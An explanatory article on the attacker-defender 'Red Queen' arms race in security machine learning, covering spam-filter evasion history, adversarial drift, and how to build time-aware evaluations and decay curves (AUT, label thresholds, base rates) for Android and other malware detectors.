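# Measuring the arms race between attackers and defenders in security machine learning: the Red Queen dynamic

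## What the Red Queen dynamic is and what can be measured about it

A learned detector is a program trained on past examples to classify files, messages or payments as malicious or benign. Email services use such detectors against spam, antivirus companies against malware (harmful software such as viruses and ransomware), and banks against fraud. These detectors tend to get worse after release, partly because the attackers they catch change what they send. The defenders update the detector, the attackers change again, and both sides can work hard for years while the share of attacks that gets through stays roughly the same. In computer security, this pattern is called the Red Queen dynamic.

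The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath, but they are still under the tree where they began. Alice objects that so much running would have got them somewhere in her own country. The Queen answers that here "it takes all the running YOU can do, to keep in the same place", and that getting anywhere else would take at least twice the speed.

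The biologist Leigh Van Valen turned the remark into a scientific hypothesis in 1973. Van Valen had set out to show that groups of organisms become likelier to go extinct as they age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017), and found that they do not. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, puts the finding as a formula. If N₀ species start out together and the extinction rate is λ per million years, the number left after t million years is

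N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt)

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/λ million years. At a rate of 0.1, that is about seven million years. The surprise was that λ stayed constant: a species that had already lasted ten million years was no safer than a new one. The rate does differ from one group of organisms to another, as Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later restated. Several leading journals, *Nature* among them, rejected the 1973 paper, so Van Valen founded a journal and printed it there.

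Van Valen argued that adaptation brings a species no safety because its surroundings consist largely of other species, which also adapt. When prey become faster, for example, predators do too. Biologists still debate this. Solé cites support from fossil mammals, but also a rival "Court Jester" model in which climate and geology dominate over long periods. Nautilus magazine reported on a University of Zurich study that rejects constant extinction for sharks and rays.

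Security writers adopted the Red Queen metaphor but not the law behind it. The fossil curves don't imply that a malware detector should lose a constant fraction of its accuracy each month. Virus Bulletin's *On the cusp of evolutionary change* (2013) applied the idea to viruses and antivirus software, and warned from biology that a competitor can overdevelop a trait that helps against one rival but does harm overall. Harang and Ducau's *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* (2018) used old models at the security company Sophos to estimate how fast malware changes.

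The metaphor also shows why the race is hard to measure, since the gap between two runners who keep level doesn't show how fast they are running. A detector that is retrained every week may catch the same share of attacks whether attackers are changing their methods quickly or not at all. To measure how fast the attackers are changing, someone has to keep a detector unchanged after its first training (a frozen detector) and test it on newer and newer attacks.

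### The race in spam filtering

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of research on attacks against machine learning, uses spam to show how such a race unfolds. Early filters either applied hand-written rules to a message's text or learned which words appear more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Spammers responded by misspelling the words most likely to give them away. They also added "good words", common in legitimate mail, which they guessed from a reference vocabulary.

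The padding works because ordinary words can offset the score of spam words. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for every word and blocks any message that scores above 5. Two spam words worth 4 points each give a message a score of 8. Adding three ordinary words worth minus 1.5 each lowers the score to 3.5, so the message gets through with both spam words still in it. Filters that add up weights this way are linear classifiers. Biggio and Roli date the first research on attacking them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool them and leave the message readable.

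Staff or users then notice spam in their inboxes, someone labels it, and the filter's owner retrains the filter on the new messages too. The misspellings get high weights, and the padding words lose some of their negative weight because they now occur in spam as well. This completes one cycle of attack, detection, response and retraining. The next cycle starts when spammers test new spellings on the updated filter.

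Retraining a filter helps only while its input still includes the part of the message that reveals it as spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, which a word-based classifier could not read however often it was retrained. As image spam surged in 2006 and 2007, defenders added hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of known spam, and optical character recognition, which extracts the text from an image. Spammers then added random noise to their images, which made the copies differ from one another and the text hard to extract. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the results looked like CAPTCHAs, the distorted puzzles that websites use to keep spam bots out. Defenders moved on to classifiers that learned from low-level visual features. Image spam has since declined, though Biggio and Roli do not credit any one countermeasure,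 and spammers went on inventing other tricks.

### Reacting and anticipating

In every round of that history, the defenders moved second. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race: the attacker studies the defence and builds an attack, then the designer studies the attack and builds a countermeasure. This approach offers no protection against an attack nobody has seen yet. In a proactive race, the designer acts as both attacker and defender before release. The designer writes down what an attacker wants, knows and can alter, simulates the attacks that follow from those assumptions, fixes the weaknesses that matter, and repeats the process. For example, a filter designer in 2004 could have asked what would happen if attackers stopped sending their messages as text.

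A Microsoft blog post uses "arms race" for rivals who arm because they expect to be attacked, and "Red Queen" for rivals who arm because they are already being attacked. Biggio and Roli use "arms race" for both.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, expect that anticipating attacks will delay each step of the reactive race, because attackers will need more time, skill and resources to find a way through, but they do not expect it to end the race. Designers can also anticipate only the attacks they can imagine. Even so, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a guide to common mistakes in the field's research, treats evaluation against attackers as mandatory.

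*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) argues that most work on adversarial machine learning tries to make evasion harder but offers little help once an attack succeeds. Research on changing data does address recovery, but it treats the change as unintentional. A system in daily use needs both to resist evasion and to recover from it, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

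### How a detector is trained and scored

Training starts with samples labeled malicious or benign. Software converts each sample into a list of numbers called features. For a program file, these might include the length of the text strings inside it and its entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. The model computes a score from the features, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error between the score and the label. This repeats over many samples. The owner then picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it is treated as malicious.

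To grade a detector, evaluators run it on labelled samples it did not see in training and count its mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test files are malicious. The detector flags 90 files, 80 of them malicious and 10 harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 80/90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.84, and is low if either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags, here 10/900, or about 1.1%. Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly, here 97%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

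The source of the test samples matters as much as the formula. The standard method of k-fold cross-validation divides the collected data at random into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. This method assumes that data in use will follow the same distribution as the collected data, which Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker who adapts breaks that assumption. A score from shuffled data may therefore be fair on the day a detector is released but a poor guide to its performance six months later.

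### Drift, and the drift that attackers cause

Drift is any change over time in the data a detector receives, whatever the cause. X denotes an item's features and Y its label. Inputs can drift, meaning a change in p(X), which is how often each kind of item appears. For example, if software companies adopt a new programming tool, files with unfamiliar features become common, but each file's correct label stays the same.

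The base rate p(Y), the share of malicious items among everything the detector processes, can also drift. Suppose that in the example above only 10 files in 1,000 are malicious instead of 100, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The detector now flags 8 malicious files and 11 benign ones. Precision falls from 0.89 to 0.42 and F1 from 0.84 to 0.55, although attackers haven't changed any files and the detector separates the classes as well as before.

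The probability of a label given an input, p(Y|X), can also change. For example, intruders may start using a remote-control program that only office technicians installed last year. The file's features are the same, but it is now more likely to be malicious.

These forms overlap. A change in the base rate p(Y) alone also changes the mix of inputs, p(X), and the probability of each class given an input, p(Y|X), because the joint distribution p(X,Y) is the product of p(Y) and p(X|Y). The names of the forms describe where in the data a change appears, not who or what caused it.

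Adversarial drift is defined by its cause. The term goes back to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013). Baqazi's course summary of that paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, describes adversarial drift as changes that attackers design to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Sethi and Kantardzic adopt the term and give it three distinguishing features: only the malicious samples change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and the change aims to make that classifier fail. The change depends on the classifier because the attacker probes it before evading it, a point they trace to work by Barreno and colleagues in 2006.

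The two definitions differ in some edge cases. Sethi and Kantardzic count a change only if the deployed model's performance drops, which would exclude an attacker who is still preparing, for instance by slipping misleading samples into the data for the next retraining. Both definitions center on drift that happens because attackers respond to the deployed detector, which is the sense that matters for measurement.

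The attacks a defender sees depend on the detector deployed. Attackers misspell words to evade a filter that scores words, and add noise to images to evade one that matches image fingerprints. A different detector would have led to different attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic see this as an opportunity, since the designer has some control over which drifts are possible. For an evaluator it is mostly a problem, because an archive of old malware shows how attackers responded to the detectors of its time, not how they would respond to the one being tested.

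In the extreme case, attackers learn so much about the training data that their samples perfectly imitate benign ones in every feature the detector uses. Sethi and Kantardzic call this "data nullification", following Kantchelian and colleagues. Retraining on those features then can't separate malicious samples from benign ones, and analysts must find new features by hand. Sethi and Kantardzic would accept slightly easier evasion in exchange for attacks that defenders can still detect and recover from, which is unusual in a field that mostly rewards making detectors harder to evade.

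Establishing how much real drift is adversarial is harder than the definition suggests. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, a doctoral thesis, attributes drift to malicious actors' efforts to avoid detection. Those efforts surely account for some of it, but criminals also switch to new targets, tools and ways of making money, and would do so even if no detector existed. A falling score alone doesn't show which of these caused the drift.

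### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The speed of the arms race can mean how quickly a detector loses performance, how quickly malicious samples are replaced, how the resources an attacker needs to evade detection change, or how long each side takes to respond. Each needs its own measurement because any of them can change while the others do not.

Loss of performance is the fall in recall, precision or F1 between a detector's release and some later date. Measuring it requires a frozen detector and dated, labelled samples. The result combines the effects of all causes, including the harmless shift in base rate worked through above.

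Turnover is the share of malicious samples replaced in a given period by ones that look new to an older model. A detector can still perform well when turnover is high. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that alarms that monitor only the features of incoming data keep going off for changes that don't harm the classifier. Researchers can also study change in malware without measuring a detector's accuracy. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, in *On temporal population drift in malware families*, ordered samples from six malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code or origin) by timestamp and calculated how similar the samples were to one another.

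The cost of evasion is the number of alterations or test submissions, or the amount of time or money, that an attacker needs to get a sample past the detector. No archive records it, so someone has to carry out the attack to measure it. Biggio and Roli show why it matters with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but the other holds up better as attacks grow stronger, so a buyer who compares only their accuracy without attacks picks the wrong one. A detector's record can also stay steady despite a low cost of evasion if attackers have not yet tried to evade it. The cost may change as the data changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which covers more than a decade of Android apps, notes that researchers have studied drift and resistance to attack extensively but separately, and that the interaction between them remains poorly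 characterised.

Response time includes how long attackers need to find a working evasion after each update and how long defenders need to notice it, label it and deploy a fix. Measuring it requires a log of dated events. Biggio and colleagues treat the speed of recovery as a separate goal from finding weaknesses before release. Labels are often the bottleneck for defenders, and *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) lists late labels among the field's main problems, alongside drift and attacks. Response times also depend heavily on the kind of attack. A spammer can send test messages to their own mailbox and learn the outcome in minutes, whereas a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later. Response times from malware are therefore a poor guide to those in fraud, even though the four quantities apply to both.

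A hypothetical example shows how the two response times combine. Suppose attackers need 2 days to get past each new version of a detector, defenders then need 14 days to replace it, and the detector catches no attacks during those 14 days. The detector is useless for 14 of every 16 days, or 88% of the time. Halving the defenders' delay to 7 days or doubling the attackers' delay to 4 days would each lower this to 78%.

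## Preparing data that can show decay

A decay curve plots a detector's performance against the time since its training, and its shape depends partly on how the evaluator assembled the data. Poor sampling can hide a real decline or create a false one. Most research on this problem uses Android apps, because the AndroZoo archive has more than 25 million of them with dates and antivirus results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues call Android the only malware domain with large, dated collections of both malicious and benign files.

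### Three constraints

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) sets three constraints on a fair test. It divides the data into a training set Tr and a test set Ts, cuts the test period into slots of length Δ (often a month), and scores the detector on each slot.

Every training sample must be older than every test sample:

time(sᵢ) < time(sⱼ) for every sᵢ in Tr and every sⱼ in Ts

A division of the data that meets this condition is a time-aware split.

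Malicious and benign samples must also come from the same period. For the slot that starts at time t, this means

t_min ≤ time(s) ≤ t_max for every s in [t, t + Δ)

with the same two limits for both classes. Suppose an evaluator pairs malware from 2014 with benign apps from 2018. A detector could separate them by looking for Android functions that didn't exist in 2014, and it would learn nothing about malware.

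Finally, the share of malware in the test set, δ, must be close to the estimated base rate in real use, σ̂:

δ ≈ σ̂

Kan and colleagues measured the effect of breaking these rules, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They tested Drebin, an Android detector that adds up weights for an app's permissions, function calls and network addresses, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. In the realistic setting, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018. The table gives F1 for detectors trained on data with 10% malware.

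| Setting | Drebin, 10% malware in test | DeepDrebin, 10% | Drebin, 90% malware in test | DeepDrebin, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Test apps both older and newer than training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Realistic: all test apps newer, periods matched | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

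Drebin scores 0.85 when the evaluator shuffles all five years of apps together, but 0.47 when it classifies apps newer than its training data. A higher share of malware in the test set also raises its score, because precision rises while recall stays about the same. When malware makes up 90% of both the training and test sets, both detectors score 0.98 in cross-validation.

Mismatched periods are a different kind of error because they don't reliably raise the score. They lower Drebin's score by 0.17 compared with the realistic setting and leave DeepDrebin's almost unchanged. The detectors probably learned signs of an app's age that stopped matching the classes in the test. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a broken constraint by assuming the true score is lower.

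### Why random splits leak the future

A detector trained on one member of a malware family can usually detect others. Suppose a new family with 50 variants appears in 2017. In each round, ten-fold cross-validation trains the detector on about 45 of them and tests it on the rest, whereas a detector trained in 2014 would have had none of them in its training data.

For *BODMAS*, a dataset of Windows programs, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues trained a detector on samples from before October 2019 and tested it month by month. In October 2019 it missed 43% of the malware from families absent from its training data, but only 3.4% from families that were present. In September 2020 the figures were 16.4% and 5.8%. A random split hides most of this difference because it leaves few families out of the training data.

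Duplicates leak test data into training even more directly. In *Better Call Graphs*, Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of the apps in two common research datasets were copies of others under different names. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the detector can label the second correctly by memorizing the first. Removing the copies lowered scores by up to 18.5%.

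Deduplication can distort a time series too. Hossain and colleagues kept only the oldest copy of each app in their own dataset, which left fewer samples from 2023 to 2025. Users still encounter old malware that someone has uploaded again, so a test that excludes these copies may show a steeper decline in detector performance than users would experience.

### Labels from antivirus engines

Researchers cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of apps by hand, so they rely on VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. Kan and colleagues count an app as benign if no engine flags it and as malicious if at least four do. They discard the uncertain apps in between, about 9% of AndroZoo. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about a million Android apps, follows the same rule. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two,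 which earlier research found to be the lowest that gives stable labels. APIGraph, another widely used Android dataset, uses a threshold of 15.

The threshold also determines which malware enters the test. A threshold of four engines excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags, according to Chow and colleagues. In LAMDA, raising the threshold from four engines to ten would remove 58% of the malware. The excluded apps are those that antivirus engines disagree about, and they tend to be hard for learned detectors as well.

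*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, compared two versions of the same dataset. Detectors missed 63.8% of malware from 2022 when at least two antivirus engines had to flag an app for it to be labeled malware, and 46.9% when at least four had to. The 17-point improvement came from the stricter definition of malware, which made the task easier.

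A high threshold can also flatten a decay curve. Chow and colleagues tested HCC, a neural-network detector, on the APIGraph dataset and on versions of it rebuilt with lower thresholds. Over the last 18 months, its average F1 was 0.84 at 15 engines, 0.79 at four and 0.68 at two. Over the full test period, the gap between 15 engines and two was about half as large (0.84 against 0.77), so most of the hidden decline came at the end. They found no significant effect on a second dataset, Transcendent.

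Haque and colleagues conclude that the threshold makes little difference to F1, but their experiment doesn't settle how much the choice matters. They tested malware that exactly four engines flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. Evaluators normally set a minimum instead, and a minimum of four also includes malware that more than four engines flagged.

Labels also change after the evaluator has collected them. Haque and colleagues compared the counts stored in AndroZoo with newer VirusTotal reports. Of the apps from 2017 that they had labelled as malware, 5.2% now count as benign, compared with 3.2% for 2018 and less than 1% for every other year. Changes in the other direction are more common. The number of engines flagging an app had grown by more than half for 78% of the 2013 malware, but for only 7% of the 2022 malware.

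New malware may start out with few detections and gain more later. An evaluator who labels last month's files today will discard some of the hardest ones as uncertain and count others as benign. Chow and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels settled within about a year. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) used only apps discovered by 2019 so that their labels had time to settle. Because of this wait, a reliable decay curve always ends some time before the present.

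Settled labels bring later knowledge into the training set, because the time-order constraint applies to samples but not to their labels. If an evaluator trains a detector on apps from 2021 labeled with antivirus reports from 2025, the detector benefits from four years of analysis that no defender had in 2021. A strict simulation would train with labels from the reports available on the training date and score against the settled labels.

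### Dates that can't be trusted

An Android app can have several dates. The "dex date" inside the file records when someone last built or modified the app's code. App stores record the upload date, VirusTotal records the date of first submission, and AndroZoo records when its crawler found the app.

Attackers can easily change the dex date, and Android's standard build tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date also misplaces old malware that returns. Antivirus companies told Chow and colleagues that they still see samples circulating years after the samples first appeared. Chow and colleagues also rebuilt the Transcendent dataset twice using the same dex-date range, once from the apps AndroZoo held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025, and got different mixes of families.

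Dates from third parties can also be unreliable. Chow and colleagues compared dates for 430,000 apps with the dates the apps were uploaded to Google Play, Android's main app store. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's submission dates matched the upload dates no better than random dates did. AndroZoo's crawl dates matched somewhat better. The researchers recommend using upload dates, which show when users could first get the app from that store.

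Unreliable dex dates weaken some of the evidence above. Transcendent uses dex dates, and its dataset has the same years, label threshold and number of apps as that of Kan and colleagues, so the two are evidently the same collection. Hossain and colleagues also use dex dates, for apps from 2017 onward, when many files no longer carried a true date. Bad dates are unlikely to have caused the large gap between random and realistic splits, since random errors would make the two splits more alike. The exact month in which a detector's score falls is less certain.

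Windows programs have no central store that supplies upload dates. Yang and colleagues use VirusTotal's first-seen dates instead. Email servers and payment systems record when each item arrived, so evaluators of spam and fraud detectors largely avoid the dating problem, though they still have to wait for labels.

### When a changing mix looks like decay

The Better Call Graphs dataset has 3,897 benign apps and 52 malicious ones from 2021, but about twice as many malicious apps as benign ones from 2022. Hossain and colleagues split the data at the end of April 2022, then trained and tested separately on each half. The task was to sort apps into 26 classes, one benign and 25 types of malware. Average accuracy was 88.8% on the older half and 62.8% on the newer, which they take as a sign that recent apps are harder to classify.

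But benign apps made up 84.9% of the older test set and 32.7% of the newer one. A program that always answered "benign" would have lost 52 points of accuracy, twice as much as the real classifiers lost. The classifiers' lead over that program grew from about 4 points to 30. Recent apps may well be harder to classify, but we can't tell from these accuracy figures. Hossain and colleagues warn that the changed mix of benign and malicious apps may have contributed to the drop.

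F1 can also fall when a year has less malware, even if the detector works just as well. Haque and colleagues aimed to include 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year in LAMDA, but recent malware was scarce, and the dataset has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. With 50,000 benign apps a year, a detector that always caught 80% of malware and raised false alarms on 1% of benign apps would have an F1 of 0.88 in a year with 50,000 malicious apps, 0.66 with 794 and 0.07 with 23.

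The source of the files can mislead a detector in a similar way. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other sources, and it scored an F1 of 0.90 on a test set built the same way. When they swapped the sources, with malware from Google Play and benign apps from elsewhere, it scored 0.08. Drebin had mostly learned where apps came from. In APIGraph, nearly all the benign apps are on Google Play, while 82% of the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. If the balance of sources in such a dataset shifts over the years, the resulting drop in score can look like drift in the malware.

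### Ten percent malware or half?

Kan and colleagues chose a malware rate of 10% as a rough average of several estimates for Android. The estimates were 6% from a security company's data, 8% from an academic study, and between 6% and 10% from Google's 2017 report, while 16.3% of AndroZoo was malicious in 2023. They warn against treating 10% as universal, since most network traffic is benign but most of the software downloads in one study were malicious. Chow and colleagues keep the 10% for consistency, though they doubt it still holds.

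Haque and colleagues prefer an even split because it exposes a detector to more malware families and stops it from learning mainly what benign apps look like. These are good reasons to balance the training set, which the constraints allow, but not the test set. Chow and colleagues built two datasets with the same 19,645 malicious apps but different numbers of benign ones. Drebin's average F1 over time was 0.59 on the dataset with 42% malware and 0.43 on the one with 10%.

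An evaluator who reports recall R and the false positive rate F separately can work out precision for any base rate π:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, F1 is 0.82 if 6% of apps are malicious and 0.86 if 16.3% are. With a 5% false positive rate, the values are 0.62 and 0.78. For a decay curve, keeping the share of malicious apps the same in every slot matters more than getting it exactly right. Fixing the share removes one real effect, since users would notice if malware became rarer and a larger part of the alerts were false. That effect is better plotted as a separate curve.

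### Checks before drawing the curve

Chow and colleagues reviewed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations. An evaluator can catch most of these faults with a few quick tests.

1. Count the malicious and benign samples in every slot, and merge or drop the thin ones. Transcendent has only 75 samples for December 2016, and leaving that month out raises HCC's average F1 from 0.46 to 0.49.
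2. Score a program that flags everything. Its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which depends only on the malware share, so its curve should be flat. If it slopes, the class mix is changing.
3. Run a random split on the same data. If it gives the same score as the time-aware split, either little has changed or the dates are wrong.
4. Test each source separately. A detector that does well only when malicious and benign files come from different places has learned the places.
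5. Download fresh antivirus reports and redraw the curve at a second threshold. A decline that appears at only one threshold needs an explanation.
6. Keep tuning out of the test period. *More Is Never Less* (2026) trains on 2021, uses the first half of 2022 for validation, and reports results only for the 30 months after that.
7. Repeat the test from several starting years. Drebin's average F1 in the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on Transcendent, depending on the training year, so a single start date can make a detector look much better or worse than it usually is.

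## Measuring how fast a frozen detector gets worse

To draw a decay curve, an evaluator trains a detector once, runs it unchanged on data from each later month, and plots one score per month. The curve shows how much performance the detector lost and when.

### From training to curve

1. Train the detector on the oldest part of the data, for example one year, and set its threshold with data from that same year.
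2. Freeze the model, the threshold and the list of features. Kan and colleagues cut Drebin's list from over two million features to 10,000 using only apps from 2014. A list drawn up with later apps would carry knowledge of the future into the test.
3. Divide the later data into slots of equal length, usually months, and score each slot separately. Record recall and the false positive rate as well as F1, because F1 can't show which kind of error grew.
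4. Plot the scores, then summarise them.

The curve varies more by chance when each slot has few malicious samples. If a slot holds n malicious samples and the detector's true recall is R, the measured recall has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). With 100 malicious samples and a true recall of 0.70, the standard error is 0.046, so the measured recall will usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79. Kan and colleagues have at least 1,000 apps in nearly every month, about a tenth of them malicious, so a change of a few percentage points in their smallest months could be chance.

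A score for one slot alone is a point estimate. A cumulative estimate instead pools all samples from the start of the test up to the end of that slot. Suppose a detector meets the same number of malicious files each month:

| Recall | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative estimate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The cumulative line understates the collapse in month 3 and keeps falling in month 4, even though the detector did better that month. Kan and colleagues therefore prefer point estimates and use cumulative ones only to show a smoothed trend. The F1 of 0.47 given earlier for Drebin in the realistic setting is evidently a pooled score of this kind, covering all four test years.

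### Summarising the curve with AUT

Kan and colleagues summarise a decay curve by its area under time, or AUT:

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(X_k) + P(X_(k+1))]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

P is the chosen measure, such as F1 or recall. N is the number of test slots, and P(X_k) is the point estimate for slot k. X_k is the slot's position on the time axis, W + kΔ, where W is the length of the training period and Δ is the length of a slot. Each term in the sum averages the point estimates of two neighbouring slots, which gives the area under the straight line between them. Dividing by N − 1, the number of lines, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

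For the four months above, the three averages are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.45, so the AUT for recall is 0.63. The plain mean of the four scores is 0.65. The two differ because AUT gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, which hardly matters over 48 months.

An AUT means little unless the reader knows which metric it summarizes and what period it covers. Drebin, trained on 2014 data, has an AUT for F1 of 0.72 over the first 12 months and 0.50 over 48 months. Over 48 months, its AUT is 0.75 for precision but only 0.39 for recall.

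### Does a detector have a half-life?

It would be convenient to describe a detector's decline by one rate, as Van Valen did for extinctions. If the score loses the same fraction every month, it has a half-life h. Given an average score of A₁ in one period and A₂ in a period m months later,

h = m × ln 2 / ln(A₁/A₂)

Applied to Drebin's yearly AUTs, the formula gives a different answer for each pair of years.

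| Test year | AUT for F1 | Half-life, from this year and the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 24 months |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 31 months |
| 2018 | 0.39 | none, since the score did not fall |

An evaluator who fitted the 24-month half-life at the end of 2016 would have predicted 0.36 for 2017 and 0.26 for 2018. The first forecast is close, but the second is a third too low, so the decline does not follow one constant rate.

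The formula also assumes that F1 decays to zero. When 10% of apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.18, so an evaluator could reasonably use that as the floor instead. The half-lives then become 17 and 18 months, and the last pair still has none. A half-life can describe one stretch of a curve, but it depends on the choice of floor and is a poor basis for a forecast.

### What a single AUT hides

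Drebin and the neural network DeepDrebin have almost the same AUT over 48 months, 0.50 and 0.49. Shorter windows show where they differ.

| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7–12 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 13–18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 19–24 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 25–30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 31–36 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 37–42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 43–48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

DeepDrebin did better in the second year and worse in the third. The original *TESSERACT* study (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), which had two test years, found the neural network more resistant to decay. Kan and colleagues extended the study and withdrew that conclusion once they had four years of results. For a buyer who replaces detectors every year, the right comparison covers only the first 12 months, over which Drebin leads by 0.72 to 0.69.

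Both detectors also recovered in the second half of 2017. Because they were frozen, the recovery must have come from the data. The apps in those months may have looked more like those of 2014, or their labels or dates may have been unusual.

Measured in three-month windows, Drebin scored 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in its first three quarters, then 0.62 in the fourth. A half-life fitted after nine months would have been decades long. In the last quarter of 2018, Drebin fell to 0.14 and DeepDrebin to 0.13, which is worse than flagging every app. The yearly figure of 0.39 for 2018 includes both that quarter and one at 0.55.

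AUT measures the average height of the curve, so a good detector that decays can have the same AUT as a mediocre one that doesn't. A detector that scored 0.50 every month for four years would match Drebin's AUT. Reporting the first slot's score beside the AUT removes most of this ambiguity.

The choice of training year can also favour one detector by luck. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test from several starting points and reporting the average AUT, which they call A-AUT, and how much the results vary. If two detectors have similar averages, they recommend reporting the separate AUTs as well.

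### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues' LAMDA dataset of about a million Android apps covers 2013 to 2025, which allows a much longer test. The team trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a first test period with little drift. The other two test periods were 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. The tests skip 2015 because the archive had no usable entries for that year.

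The best detector in the first period was LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. The figures after ± are standard deviations across years and repeated training runs.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 ± 0.002 | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 2.7% ± 0.5 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 ± 0.282 | 50.5% ± 30.8 | 1.9% ± 1.0 |
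| 2018–2025 | 0.472 ± 0.273 | 64.1% ± 23.0 | 1.3% ± 1.0 |

The detector went from missing one in 57 malicious apps to missing nearly two in three, while its false alarms became slightly rarer. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behaved more consistently over the years. The other three detectors showed the same pattern, with F1 between 0.42 and 0.48 in the last period.

The averages hide very large differences between years. The middle period contains only two years, so a standard deviation of 0.28 implies an F1 of about 0.87 in 2016 and 0.32 in 2017. Scores then rose from 2018 to a higher level in 2019–2022, before falling sharply again between 2023 and 2024. A detector trained in 2014 did better on malware from 2020 than on malware from 2017, so a straight line through the three averages would misrepresent how its performance changed.

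The final drop is the least certain part. LAMDA has very little malware from 2024 and 2025, yet each year counts equally in the average. With only 23 malicious apps from 2025, chance could move the measured recall by about 20 points either way. The scarcity of malware also lowers F1, but it can't explain the rise in missed malware.

The first test period is slightly too easy, because December 2013 is older than most of the training data. Haque and colleagues also built their feature list from all years, which breaks the rule about freezing the features. Neither fault is large enough to explain a fall of this size.

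Kan and colleagues also found a trough in 2017, which makes this one more credible. But the two results aren't independent, because both teams used AndroZoo and the same labelling rule. LAMDA's malware labels are least stable for 2017, too.

The same four kinds of detector aged differently on APIGraph when Haque and colleagues trained them on its apps from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014, then held steady, averaging 0.68 in 2015–2018. APIGraph's high labelling threshold may have hidden some of the later decline. The measured speed of decay can therefore differ considerably between two datasets for the same kind of malware.

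### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues ran shorter tests on two other file types and found weaker drift in both than in Android apps. Boosted decision trees trained on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017 in the EMBER dataset had an AUT for F1 of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A PDF detector trained on four weeks of data from 2012 had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks. They attribute the difference to Windows' slower development cycle and the stability of the PDF format.

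The three AUTs aren't directly comparable because their windows differ. Averaging Drebin's quarterly scores over 21 months gives about 0.64, so the Windows score is still higher over an equal period. But a file in the EMBER test counts as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flag it, compared with four in the Android test, and 37% of the EMBER files are malicious, compared with 10%. Both differences tend to raise F1 on EMBER.

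The EMBER curve also has a step at the start of 2018, when recall fell markedly and F1 then settled at a lower level. EMBER's creators deliberately put more evasive malware into the 2018 part, so their choice of files explains some of the drop.

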